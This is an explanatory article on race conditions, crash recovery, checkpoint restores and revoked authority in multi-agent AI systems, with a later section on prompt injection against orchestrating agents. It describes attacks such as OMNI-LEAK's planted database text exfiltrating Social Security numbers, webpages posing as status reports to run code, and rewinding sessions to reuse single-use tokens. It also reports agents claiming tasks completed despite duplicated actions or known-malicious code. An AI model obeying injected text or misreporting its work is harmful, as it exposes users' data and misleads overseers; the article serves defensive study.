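In *TOCTOU Race Conditions in Multi-Agent Systems*, the security blogger joe-b-security gives an example of two agents that handle the same customer accounts. Someone requests a refund of $4,800 on a stolen account. The refund agent reads the account at 0 milliseconds and finds it active. The fraud agent flags the account at 80 milliseconds and begins to freeze it. The refund agent issues the payment at 150 milliseconds, and the freeze takes effect at 200. The account is correctly frozen, but the money has already gone. Tests that run one agent at a time would miss this fault.

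The proposed remedy is to make the check and the change indivisible, using a transaction, a version check or compare-and-swap. In this timeline, their effects would differ. If the fraud agent took a lock at 80 milliseconds, the refund agent would have to wait and would then see a frozen account. A version check would stop the refund only if the freeze landed before the payment. Here it would let the refund through, because nothing in the account had changed by 150 milliseconds. The fraud agent could close most of the gap by writing a brief "under review" mark as soon as it became suspicious, if the refund could proceed only when the mark was absent.

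joe-b-security noticed that a draft security standard had no requirement for this situation. The standard is the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of testable requirements from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. An earlier draft of its chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, covers nearby problems in detail. It requires approvals that expire, work only once and apply to the exact action. It also requires a fresh authorisation check on every call, and separate memory for each agent. But a system could meet all of these requirements and still let another agent change an account between the check and the payment.

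joe-b-security proposed a requirement for indivisible operations on shared state and reports that the project accepted it, without saying which release contains it. OWASP has published version 1.0 of the standard, with 191 requirements, and no longer changes that version. Work continues on version 1.01.

OWASP had already addressed the general problem in its older standard for web applications. Version 4 prohibits important processes, including access control, from sharing unsynchronised state, and at its strictest level also requires them to resist stale checks. AISVS supplements the web standard, so a team that applied both thoroughly should have covered the refund example. The requirement is still worth stating in AISVS, because a team that used only that standard could have overlooked the problem.

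Coordination and permission also need separate controls. In Claude Code's agent teams, every teammate starts with the lead's permission settings, according to Osmani. If the user has switched off permission checks for the lead, the whole team starts without them. The lock on the task list still ensures that only one teammate claims a dangerous task, but it doesn't check whether a teammate should be allowed to carry it out.

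### Transactions for tool calls

Agents increasingly make several tool calls in parallel. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists races between calls that change state as one of the main obstacles to stable systems. Several research groups are therefore trying to extend database transactions to tools in general.

CoAgent, built by Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, relies on the model to judge whether a change matters. It fixes the agents' order at launch. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides what to repair. If writes arrive in the wrong order, ordinary code undoes them and reapplies them in the right order. Each tool therefore needs a matching undo operation, and an agent calling a tool that lacks one must wait until all earlier agents have finished.

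The fixed order prevents endless repairs. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y and another must set y to half of x. If each reacted to every change by the other, they would halve the numbers forever. With a fixed order, notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, so the process ends.

In the canary scenario, B received a notification when A repaired the service, and B changed only the canary's image. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other, 53.1 with locks and 63.7 with optimistic concurrency control. Across all ten scenarios, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn but used 15% more tokens. Uncoordinated agents reached a correct result in only 13% of runs.

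CoAgent still failed in five of 100 runs because an agent wrongly decided that a notification didn't matter. That may be acceptable for a canary release, but a permission check shouldn't depend on a model's judgement in this way. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) instead proposes having a model predict how strictly to isolate the agents for each task. A wrong prediction could weaken the protection for a whole group of agents.

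Atomix leaves these decisions to ordinary code. A small adapter around each tool records what a call reads and changes, and whether its effect can be undone. Atomix lets reversible calls run at once and cancels them if the transaction fails. It holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, until the transaction commits. Let R(T) be everything that transaction T has read or changed, and e(T) its position in the order of work. For each resource r, frontier(r) marks how far the earlier work on r has finished. T can commit only when

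frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

In the shop-order tests, Atomix allowed no conflicts and caused no waiting. Optimistic checking did as well on both measures, but when a real model did the planning, it rejected three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested workflows that failed before an email should go out, and a harder case that combined conflicts between agents with random tool failures. The table compares Atomix with four other methods.

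| Method | Emails sent in error, out of 500 | Clean runs, 10% failure rate | Clean runs, 30% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 84% | 65% |
| Reserve first, then confirm | 0 | 79% | 63% |
| Act first, then compensate | 400 | 68% | 24% |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 | 63% | 25% |
| No transactions | 500 | 67% | 17% |

The difference between Atomix and reserving first is too small to be conclusive. Optimistic checking and a lock on the whole workflow also came close in the combined test, where they scored 82% and 81% at the lower failure rate. Atomix's main practical advantage is that one design handles both conflicts and irreversible actions, with about 17 lines of code for each tool's adapter.

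Those few lines become part of the trusted computing base. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, 300 of the 500 emails went out in error. In another test, adapters that listed too few of the affected resources let through 66 conflicts in 200 trials. Shell commands are especially hard to describe, since a single command can read or change almost anything. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues cite S-Bus, a system that tracks reads through its tool interface and missed 74% of the reads in its coding tests.

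Atomix also can't guarantee that actions on two outside services either both take effect or both fail. If a transaction has to make a payment and then send an email, Atomix releases the two actions one after the other, so a lasting failure between them leaves the payment made and the email unsent. Atomix can record which action succeeded, but preventing this partial completion would require both services to support a joint commit, and most don't.

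## When a session's record and the platform disagree

Even a single agent's session record can disagree with the platform. The harness may crash after carrying out an action but before logging it, or an administrator may revoke a permission that the session has cached. Shared software can deliver one user's data to another user's session, and a fault in the harness can remove part of the history before the model sees it.

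### A payment just before a crash

Suppose a worker has to pay a supplier $500. The harness must call the payment service and write a log entry, and it may crash between the two steps. The table shows what happens if a new harness then continues from the log.

| Order of steps | State after the crash | What the new harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then log | Paid, but not in the log | Pays again |
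| Log, then pay | In the log, but not paid | Skips the payment |
| Log the planned payment with a key, pay with that key, log the result | A planned payment with no result | Sends the same request with the same key |

The key in the last row is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Closing an account is idempotent, but paying $500 is not. To make the payment safe to repeat, the harness generates a random identifier, saves it in the log and sends it with the request. The payment service stores the identifier with the result. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the stored result without making another payment.

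The harness has to save the key before it sends the request, because otherwise a crash could erase the only copy. The payment service also has to record the key and make the payment in one indivisible step. Otherwise, like the harness, it could crash between acting and recording, and its record would not match what happened.

### Why looking first doesn't always work

Without a key, the new harness could check with the payment service whether the payment exists. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works. Li gave nine models tasks, such as billing customers and announcing software releases, on six simulated services and made some requests fail in ways that left their outcome unclear.

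When a request succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had taken effect before trying again. When the request was delayed and took effect 90 seconds later, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent a second request before the first arrived. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, since the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

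Li also proves that checking whether a request has run can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose a request times out at t₀. It may never run, or it may run at t₀ + δ. Let λ be the delay before a completed action becomes visible to an agent that checks. If the first request never runs, an agent that always finishes the task must send a second by some time t₀ + T. If δ > T + λ, the agent sees the same thing in both cases up to t₀ + T, so it also sends a second request when the first is only late.

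If the service guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ, the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then check whether the request went through. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes avoided duplicates and finished the task in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% of runs succeeded with an hour's wait, and the average run took about 50 minutes. When the harness attached keys automatically, 94% of runs succeeded and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

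An agent that can't reliably check whether an action already went through may do better by asking a person. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated fewer actions on services that offered no way to check (13%) than on those that did (about 30%), because when they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator. The operator was simulated and always knew the answer, which a real one might not.

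Automatic retries in the harness cut the share of correct runs from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated the request before the model received any sign of a problem. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the user may not find out about the duplicate either.

### When an idempotency key can't help

A key has no effect if the service ignores it, and many services do. It also fails if the service deletes keys after a day and the session resumes after two days. When Li added key support to every simulated service, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents resent with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second.

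A model is especially likely to change the key after the harness restores an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the session), because it then writes the request again from scratch. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference number. After each restore, the model invented a new number. The bank paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

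An attacker could exploit this. In the paper's example, the person receiving the money also runs a receipt service that the agent calls after the transfer. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework then restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again. Each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records because it has its own reference number.

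The harness should therefore choose the key and keep it where a restore doesn't affect it. After a crash, it can resend the exact logged request before it calls the model. But if the model has already written a new request, the harness has to decide whether that request is a repeat or a separate action.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined whether the content of a request could settle this. They studied recorded runs in which an agent wrote a block of code that made several changes and then failed partway through. No harness had crashed, but the agent had to continue from a half-finished state. They estimate that about a quarter of such recoveries did harm (95% interval, 16% to 34%). Most of the cases involved a simulated shopping app, and more than half came from one set-up of one model.

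Of the 30 harmful recoveries in the sample, 20 duplicated an action. A key computed from the exact content of each request would have matched 96 of the 113 duplicated writes, but also writes that the task needed. For example, an agent that empties a shopping cart may have to add the same product again for the next order. The other ten recoveries deleted the user's data or did something wrong for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product, and keys are not designed to stop either.

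*ACRFence* proposes that a second model compare each new request with the log. If only details such as reference numbers differ, the harness returns the old result. If the amount or recipient has changed, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng, Yang and colleagues had not built this when they published, and an attacker might be able to mislead the second model as well.

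### The external log in Managed Agents

Managed Agents originally ran each session in a single container, so a container failure destroyed the session. Anthropic then moved each session's log outside the harness and the sandbox. As the agent works, the harness calls emitEvent(id, event) to add each event to the log. If the harness crashes, the service starts another with wake(sessionId). The new harness calls getSession(id) to fetch the log and continues from the last event.

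Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says a developer can reconstruct a whole run from its session, but that can't include an action whose result never reached the log. If the harness fails after a payment goes through but before it calls emitEvent, the new harness will find at most a request with no result. Anthropic doesn't explain how the service handles this case, so a developer who connects a payment tool should give it an idempotency key.

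The same uncertainty arises if the sandbox fails. The harness reports the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude decides whether to try again in a new container. By then, the command may already have changed an external database, so Claude has to work out whether it did. Li found that strong models do this well in some cases and badly in others.

Some frameworks repeat work after a crash even when its result had reached the record. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) killed processes at chosen points and counted their effects in a separate database. LangGraph 1.2.9, LangChain's framework for agent workflows, saved a completed task's result but ran the task again after the crash. CrewAI 1.15.2, another framework, did the same, although according to its documentation it resumes without repeating completed work. CrewAI had rebuilt its saved state from the beginning, so the state looked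 correct and only the separate count showed that the action had run twice. A test of crash recovery therefore has to check the outside service as well as the session.

### Restoring only part of an agent's state

A restore can also leave a result on record after undoing the work that justified it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. If the user then restores the files from before the clean-up but keeps the conversation, the agent may release the infected project as verified. The scan and the checkpoint are both genuine, but the scan covered the cleaned files, which the restore has replaced.

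The table shows what five products restore.

| Product | What it can restore | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | Project files and outside services |
| CrewAI | Task progress, results and agents' memory | Project files and outside services |
| Hermes | Project files; it also undoes the latest turn of the conversation | Earlier conversation, running programs and outside services |
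| Cline | Project files, task history or both | Running programs and outside services |
| E2B | A sandbox's files, memory and running programs | Everything outside the sandbox |

Wu and colleagues used mismatches between a session's record and the platform to get past a malware check in Hermes, forward mail without permission in Cline and make a double payment in LangGraph. None of the attacks required corrupting a checkpoint. For the malware check, the harness could store a hash of the scanned files with the result, just as it can bind an approval to its content. If the files had changed when the session was restored, the hash would no longer match and the harness could require a new scan.

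### Authority that ends during a run

An administrator may revoke a worker's access while the worker is halfway through a job. If the worker holds a copy of the credential, and the service accepts it without asking whoever issued it, the copy keeps working until it expires. For a copy issued at time t_i with lifetime L and revoked at time t_r, the exposure is

E = max(0, t_i + L − t_r).

A token issued at 9:00 for one hour and revoked at 9:10 leaves 50 minutes of exposure. If revocation is equally likely at any point in the token's lifetime L, the average exposure is L/2. The same formula applies to a cached permission. If a user chooses "always allow" and the harness never checks the permission again, the exposure lasts for the rest of the session.

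The next table assumes an eight-hour job that takes one action every 30 seconds.

| How the worker proves its authority | Longest exposure | Most actions after revocation | Requests to the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token for the whole job | 8 hours | 960 | 1 |
| A new token every hour | 1 hour | 120 | 8 |
| A new token every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 | 96 |
| A check before every action | The gap between check and action | 1 | 960 |

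Short-lived tokens limit the damage without requiring a check for each action. They work only if the issuer won't renew a revoked token and the worker has no other credential it can use to get a new one. Checking before every action is safer, but if the issuer is down, the harness must either stop work or accept authority it can't confirm. A harness could use short-lived tokens for reading and require a fresh check for payments and deletions.

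The credential vault in Managed Agents does not give sessions their own copies of credentials. If someone changes a command-line tool's key in the vault, running sessions use the new key on their next call, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

An agent's configuration includes its tools and the limits on what it may do. The developer guide *Managed Agents* notes that running sessions keep the version they started with. This stops a long job from changing its behaviour halfway through, but an administrator who removes a dangerous tool from the configuration protects only new sessions. To keep running sessions from using the tool, the administrator would have to stop them or disable the credential that the tool uses.

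Restoring a checkpoint can bring back authority the agent has already used. In an example from Zheng, Yang and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a token valid for one deletion. An employee lets the agent use it, rewinds the session to just after the approval and tells the agent to delete a different customer's data. The restored session contains the token but no record that it was used.

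In the paper's test, a server that checked only the token's signature accepted the token again both times, while a server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. A short expiry would have left less time for this attack but wouldn't have prevented it. The server's list also needs protection from restores. The paper cites a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored Vault's database.

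### Stopping a worker that has been replaced

Orchestration code often replaces a worker that has stopped responding. But the old worker may only be waiting for a slow model call. When the call ends, the old worker continues a job that has been reassigned, and its credentials may still be valid.

A fencing token prevents the old worker from writing. It is a number that increases each time orchestration code assigns the job. The database remembers the highest number it has seen, F, and accepts a write with number f only if f ≥ F. For example:

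1. Worker A receives the job with number 33 and starts a long model call.
2. A doesn't respond in time, so orchestration code gives the job to worker B with number 34.
3. B registers 34 with the database before it reads anything.
4. A finishes its call and tries to write with number 33. The database refuses.

If B skipped step 3, the database would accept A's write because it wouldn't have received token 34 yet. A version check on the record wouldn't reliably stop A either, because A could read the latest version and then submit an update that passes the check, even though its fencing token would still be too low.

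Every system the worker can change has to check the number. A database can do this, but most email and payment services can't. The harness can send requests to those services through a gateway that checks the number first, although the gateway can't recall a request it has already passed on.

Khan found a related fault when several processes resumed the same LangGraph workflow. The workflow had paused for one human approval, and all the processes received that approval at about the same time. The approved action usually ran once for each process, and two processes on separate machines duplicated it in all ten repetitions. This could happen in practice if a message queue delivers an approval twice to a service that runs on several machines.

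Khan's optional fix makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before it does anything else. The database accepts one claim and rejects the rest. The action still needs an idempotency key, because the successful process may crash after claiming the approval, and whoever recovers the job then has to find out whether the action took place.

### Data delivered to the wrong session

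In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was a fault in redis-py, a library that OpenAI used to fetch cached user data over a shared pool of connections. The server sent each request over a connection, waited for the reply and then returned the connection to the pool. If the server cancelled a request after sending it, the connection could return to the pool with the reply still unread. The next request on that connection received the previous user's data.

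The leftover data was usually of the wrong type and caused an error, but the server accepted it when it was of the expected type. The fault became much more likely at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when a change to OpenAI's server caused many more cancellations. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active. These details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their data seen by someone else.

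The library's developers fixed the fault, and OpenAI also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The check doesn't depend on how the data got mixed up, so it would also catch a different fault in the same library or a mistake in OpenAI's own code.

A more recent flaw, CVE-2026-25536, affected tool servers built with the official MCP toolkit for TypeScript. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes two faults that appeared when a server reused the same objects for several clients.

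The more direct fault came from message numbers. Each client numbers its requests, and the standard client starts from 0. Suppose clients A and B both send request 0 at about the same time. The server's shared connection object stores A as the recipient of the answer to request 0, then replaces A with B when B's request arrives. The answer to A's request, which might contain a customer's medical record, then goes to B.

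The other fault occurred when clients had separate connection objects but shared one server object, which kept a reference to the most recently connected client. If a tool sent the user a progress update or a question while it was running, the message could reach the wrong client. A question about one customer's order could therefore appear on another customer's screen.

OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) classes the flaw as a race condition, rates its severity 7.1 out of 10, and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected. The correction is to create a new server object and a new connection object for each session, or for each request if the server doesn't keep sessions. Version 1.26.0 raises an error on unsafe reuse of these objects. Upgrading without correcting the server's code may therefore cause some requests to fail, but that is better than sending answers to the wrong recipients.

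A developer who uses a tool server alone has only one client, so the flaw doesn't arise. A multi-agent system can have a client for every worker. If ten workers handle ten customers through one shared server, an answer sent to the wrong worker enters that worker's context and then its session log. It stays there after the operator repairs the server, so the operator also has to find and clean the affected logs.

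### History that doesn't reach the model

A session can have a complete record on disk and still send the model an incomplete one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault of this kind from spring 2026.

Each new request to Claude normally includes its earlier reasoning, so the reasons for its previous edits and tool calls remain available to it. Anthropic also caches recent requests, which makes the next one cheaper. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, and the model then has to process the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would remove old reasoning from the next request and then resume sending the full history.

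Because of a mistake in the change, once a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code removed all but the latest block of reasoning from every later request until the user restarted the program. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude Code removed even the reasoning behind the current work. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked the reasons for what it had done. Each request also differed from the cached copy, so the cache stopped helping. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

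Users saw a forgetful model that repeated itself and chose odd tools. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an AI executive at the chip company AMD calling Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April in version 2.1.101. But two other changes affected Claude Code during the same weeks.

| Change | Period | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
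| Reasoning removed after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The caching fault can't explain all the complaints, since Anthropic began investigating them in early March. Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, described by InfoQ (2026), found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code. That is consistent with both the caching fault and the lower reasoning effort. In all three cases the model's weights were unchanged. Users had also complained of worse answers in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced those complaints to infrastructure bugs.

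Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Some Anthropic staff also used different builds from the public. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public build and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce the quality of Claude's work.

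Anthropic describes the fault as a quality problem and reports no security incident, but the same mechanism could cause harm. Suppose an agent works out that a folder contains a customer's only backup and decides to leave it alone. If the harness later removes that reasoning, the agent may delete the folder when the user asks it to free space. A rule against deleting the folder should therefore be in the permission system, where it still applies if the model's context is incomplete.

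To test this directly, developers could let a session sit idle, resume it for several turns and compare each request with the saved history. The harness should remove old reasoning only once, and the amount of reasoning in the requests should then grow again. In live use, the harness could record which parts of the history it sent with each request, and a sudden rise in cache misses could trigger an alert.

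Keeping the full log also makes mistakes easier to reverse. In Managed Agents, the harness can shorten the model's context while the session log keeps the original events, and the harness can later retrieve any part of them with getEvents(). The log doesn't guarantee that the harness will select the right events, but a corrected harness can send the missing ones again.

An orchestration platform can save a person's answer and then fail to use it. Khan returned a LangGraph workflow to a point where it was waiting for human input. LangGraph's documentation presents this as a way to try a different choice. The first answer had been yes, and the second was no. LangGraph saved the no but continued as though the person had said yes again. An auditor reading the saved data would find a refusal that had no effect on the workflow.

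## What happens when the orchestrating agent is misled

The faults described so far mostly arise in ordinary code, which developers can correct. If a prompt injection misleads an orchestrating agent, the attacker gains influence over every worker the agent directs, even when all the code works as intended.

### Why the risk collects in one place

An orchestrating agent reads every worker's output, decides which worker acts next and writes that worker's instructions. Let P_i be the set of actions that worker i may take. With n workers, the orchestrating agent can bring about anything in

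P_1 ∪ P_2 ∪ … ∪ P_n,

even if it has no other tools of its own. Suppose one worker can read a customer database but can't contact anyone outside the company, and another can send email but has no access to the database. Neither can leak customer data alone, but the orchestrating agent can tell the first to fetch it and the second to send it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls this semantic privilege escalation: each call in a sequence is authorised, but their combined effect goes beyond what anyone authorised. A permission check that examines one call at a time will approve them all.

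The attacker doesn't need direct access to the orchestrating agent. Hostile text can reach it through a worker with few rights:

1. A user asks for a summary of recent complaints, and the orchestrating agent gives the job to a worker that can only read them.
2. One complaint contains a demand written to look like part of the company's procedure.
3. The worker includes the demand in its summary, perhaps in its own words, as something the task requires.
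4. The harness passes the summary to the orchestrating agent as a worker's result. Nothing in it distinguishes the worker's conclusions from the stranger's demand.
5. The orchestrating agent adds the demand to its plan and delegates it to a worker with more rights.
6. That worker receives an instruction from its usual source and carries it out with valid credentials.

When an orchestrator is misled, its workers can all stay within their permissions while the session's record shows a normal delegation. Security engineers call the orchestrator in this case a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The harness can make the confusion worse. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six coding harnesses, text passed to a subagent could lose its origin and arrive labelled as a request from the user.

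### Hijacked control flow

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, gave an early demonstration of how much damage a misled orchestrating agent can do. They tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source multi-agent frameworks. A user asked the system to open a file or webpage that an attacker had prepared. Its contents imitated a status report, the kind of message that agents use to decide what to do next. An attack succeeded if the system ran the attacker's code.

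Malicious webpages succeeded in an average of 45% to 64% of runs across the models, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Older prompt injections, aimed at a single agent, succeeded in at most 1% of the runs that tested them.

The 64% figure is probably too low. For AutoGen, the paper's model-by-model results match its averages only if the figures for webpages and local files have been swapped. After recalculation, the webpage attack's success rates with AutoGen's three coordination methods are 67%, 70% and 77%.

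The models' caution gave little protection. When a user asked directly for the harmful action, systems running GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried it out, but the webpage attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs with the same model. In one run, a coding agent refused to write a harmful program, so another agent wrote it and a third ran it. In several others, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrating agent, which then told the coding agent to run the code. An agent's refusal or warning helps only if it stops the whole task.

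These experiments used models from 2024, so the rates don't describe current systems, but the problem has persisted. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) proposes a defence for multi-agent systems and tests attacks on a system of six agents. The attacker controls some of the material the agents read but none of the agents. Attacks that travelled through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Other attacks changed which worker the orchestrating agent chose, so that it sent, for example, work with legal requirements to a coding agent that had no safeguards for it.

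### A leak that access control didn't stop

Triedman and colleagues studied the execution of hostile code. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) examines data theft from a system whose access control should have prevented it. The system had an orchestrating agent, an SQL agent that turned questions into database queries, and a notification agent that sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private table of their Social Security numbers. The SQL agent could read the private table only if the current user was allowed to see it, and otherwise couldn't find out that the table existed.

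An attacker who used the system directly would therefore get nothing. Instead, the attacker planted text in the department-name field of the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question about departments. The SQL agent read the planted text, used that user's rights to fetch the Social Security numbers, and returned them with a request to forward them. The orchestrating agent passed the request to the notification agent, which emailed the numbers to the attacker.

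The access control worked as designed. It confirmed that the user was entitled to the data but did not check whether the user had asked for it.

Naik and colleagues tested ten planted texts, each written with and without knowledge of the database's layout. They ran every combination of these texts with five ordinary questions and three database sizes ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a leak only if the exact numbers reached the attacker's address. Runs that sent the numbers to the wrong address counted as failed attacks, so the results understate how often private data left the system.

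A second test left out the notification agent. The planted text was now an instruction to copy the private numbers into the public table, where people without special rights could read them. The next table shows the average number of questions needed to produce one leak. Each range covers the three database sizes.

| Model | Email, layout known | Email, layout unknown | Copy, layout known | Copy, layout unknown |
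|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 | 4 | 8–13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 | 8–10 | 42–63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 | 3–4 | 24–62 |
| o4-mini | 500 or no leak | No leak | 16–100 | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak | 9–12 | 78–500 |

Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to the email attack. Naik and colleagues report this exception without limiting it to that attack, but when the attacker knew the layout, Claude copied the private numbers into the public table about once in every ten questions. They suspect that training against phishing had taught Claude to distrust unfamiliar email addresses, although they didn't test this. A developer who had tested only the email attack with Claude would have thought the system safe.

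As with stale checks, a low rate can still matter in a busy system. GPT-4.1's lowest email rate was one in 56, which makes at least one leak more than 80% likely over 100 independent questions. Naik and colleagues warn that a rate of one in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. That assumes all 100 have privileged access and each asks one question a day that reaches the planted text, and even then the chance of a leak by the fifth day is 63%.

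The attacks also made the system less accurate. With the largest database, GPT-4.1 answered 92% of questions correctly without an attack and 62% to 65% during one. Users might notice the wrong answers but could easily take them for ordinary mistakes.

Naik and colleagues recommend monitoring every message between agents, and another of their tests suggests that the monitor should also see the original material. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed workers running GPT-4.1 mini, the system leaked about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The SQL agent's paraphrase of the planted text had hidden the text's purpose from Claude. With the roles reversed, four of the six set-ups produced no leak, and the worst leaked once in 84 questions. If a developer can afford a stronger model for only one role, these results favour giving it to the worker that reads untrusted text.

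### Does hiding the orchestrator make it less safe?

In many products, neither the workers nor the user can see the orchestrating agent. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether this affects how agents behave. The experiment had 365 runs with groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Each group had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader, and its agents received either minimal or extensive ethical instructions. Some groups discussed a coercive scenario, and others reviewed a software specification.

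Agents could speak publicly or write private notes. Fukui combined their behaviour into a "dissociation index",

DI = z(m) + z(p) − z(s),

where m is the share of actions that were private notes, p and s count protective and sexual words, and z puts each measure on a common scale. With extensive ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.975 standard deviations higher than groups with a visible leader (95% interval, 0.48 to 1.55). By the usual conventions this is a large effect. But the index measures word choice and note-taking, and nobody has shown that it tracks anything inside the model.

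The largest effect was the gap in private notes, which made up 44% of hidden orchestrators' actions and 11% of their own workers', a standardised difference of 3.56. Fukui found this while exploring the data and hadn't predicted it. A simple explanation is that the prompt told the hidden orchestrator that the other agents couldn't directly see its statements, which gave it little reason to speak publicly.

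In the software reviews, every group found at least one of the three planted errors, whatever its structure. Fukui takes this to suggest that output tests can miss changes in how agents process a task. But the keyword scoring also recorded at least one hit in all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors, so it could hardly have shown a difference between groups.

Fukui advises against hidden orchestrators in safety-critical systems but calls the advice preliminary because it rests on one model. Fukui also registered the study's hypotheses after collecting part of the data, though before analysing any of it. The agents had no tools or credentials, and nobody attacked them. The experiment is worth repeating with other models, but it is too weak a basis for a design rule. A better argument for making orchestrators visible, which doesn't depend on the experiment, is that if a worker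 knows who sent an instruction, it can check whether the sender was allowed to give it.

### Do safe agents add up to a safe system?

Chu gives a hypothetical example involving a help-desk agent and a billing agent. A customer attaches a receipt to a refund request, and the receipt contains hidden instructions for the company to approve that customer's large refunds without checks. The help-desk agent saves these instructions to its long-term memory. Six weeks later, it retrieves them while handling a new request and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. When it escalates a case to the billing agent, the billing agent receives the contaminated summary as authenticated information from another agent.

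Testing either agent alone would reveal only routine tickets and refunds. Chu concludes that the failure comes from how the agents interact, and that making each agent more robust can't replace controls on those interactions.

One explanation is that the chain failed because of a defect in the billing agent, which should have checked the refund limit and the proof of purchase itself. If it had, it would have found no exemption for this customer and refused. Chu notes that workers typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them.

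The reply works for the refund, provided the help-desk agent can't edit the records the billing agent consults. It doesn't work for OMNI-LEAK, because a notification agent that rechecked the user's authority would find that the user was entitled to see the numbers. To refuse, the agent would need to know that the request to email the numbers came from a database field, and it can't learn this from the message it receives.

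Naik and colleagues also tested this more directly by comparing an SQL agent on its own with the same agent working under an orchestrating agent. They used the attack that copies private data, with an attacker who didn't know the database's layout. With Claude Sonnet 4, the SQL agent never leaked data on its own but leaked once in 78–500 questions under an orchestrating agent that ran on the same model. These leaks were few enough that chance may explain some of the difference. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose from one in 167–250 questions to one in 42–63. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent leaked slightly less often under an orchestrating agent.

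If a "safe" agent is one that passes tests on its own, a system of safe agents can still be unsafe. A stricter definition would require each agent to verify the authority and origin of every request. A system of agents that met this definition should resist both attacks, but the agents would depend on the harness for trustworthy records of who asked for what. Signed messages between agents aren't enough, because a signature shows only which agent sent a message, and a misled worker's summary would also have a valid signature.

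### Limiting the damage

In a fixed workflow, ordinary code decides which agent runs next, so hostile text can't change the order, but this alone doesn't prevent attacks. Triedman and colleagues tested a version of AutoGen that called its agents in a preset order, and attacks still succeeded in 58% to 77% of runs involving local files and webpages. The order included an agent that could run code, and each agent could see part of what the others had written.

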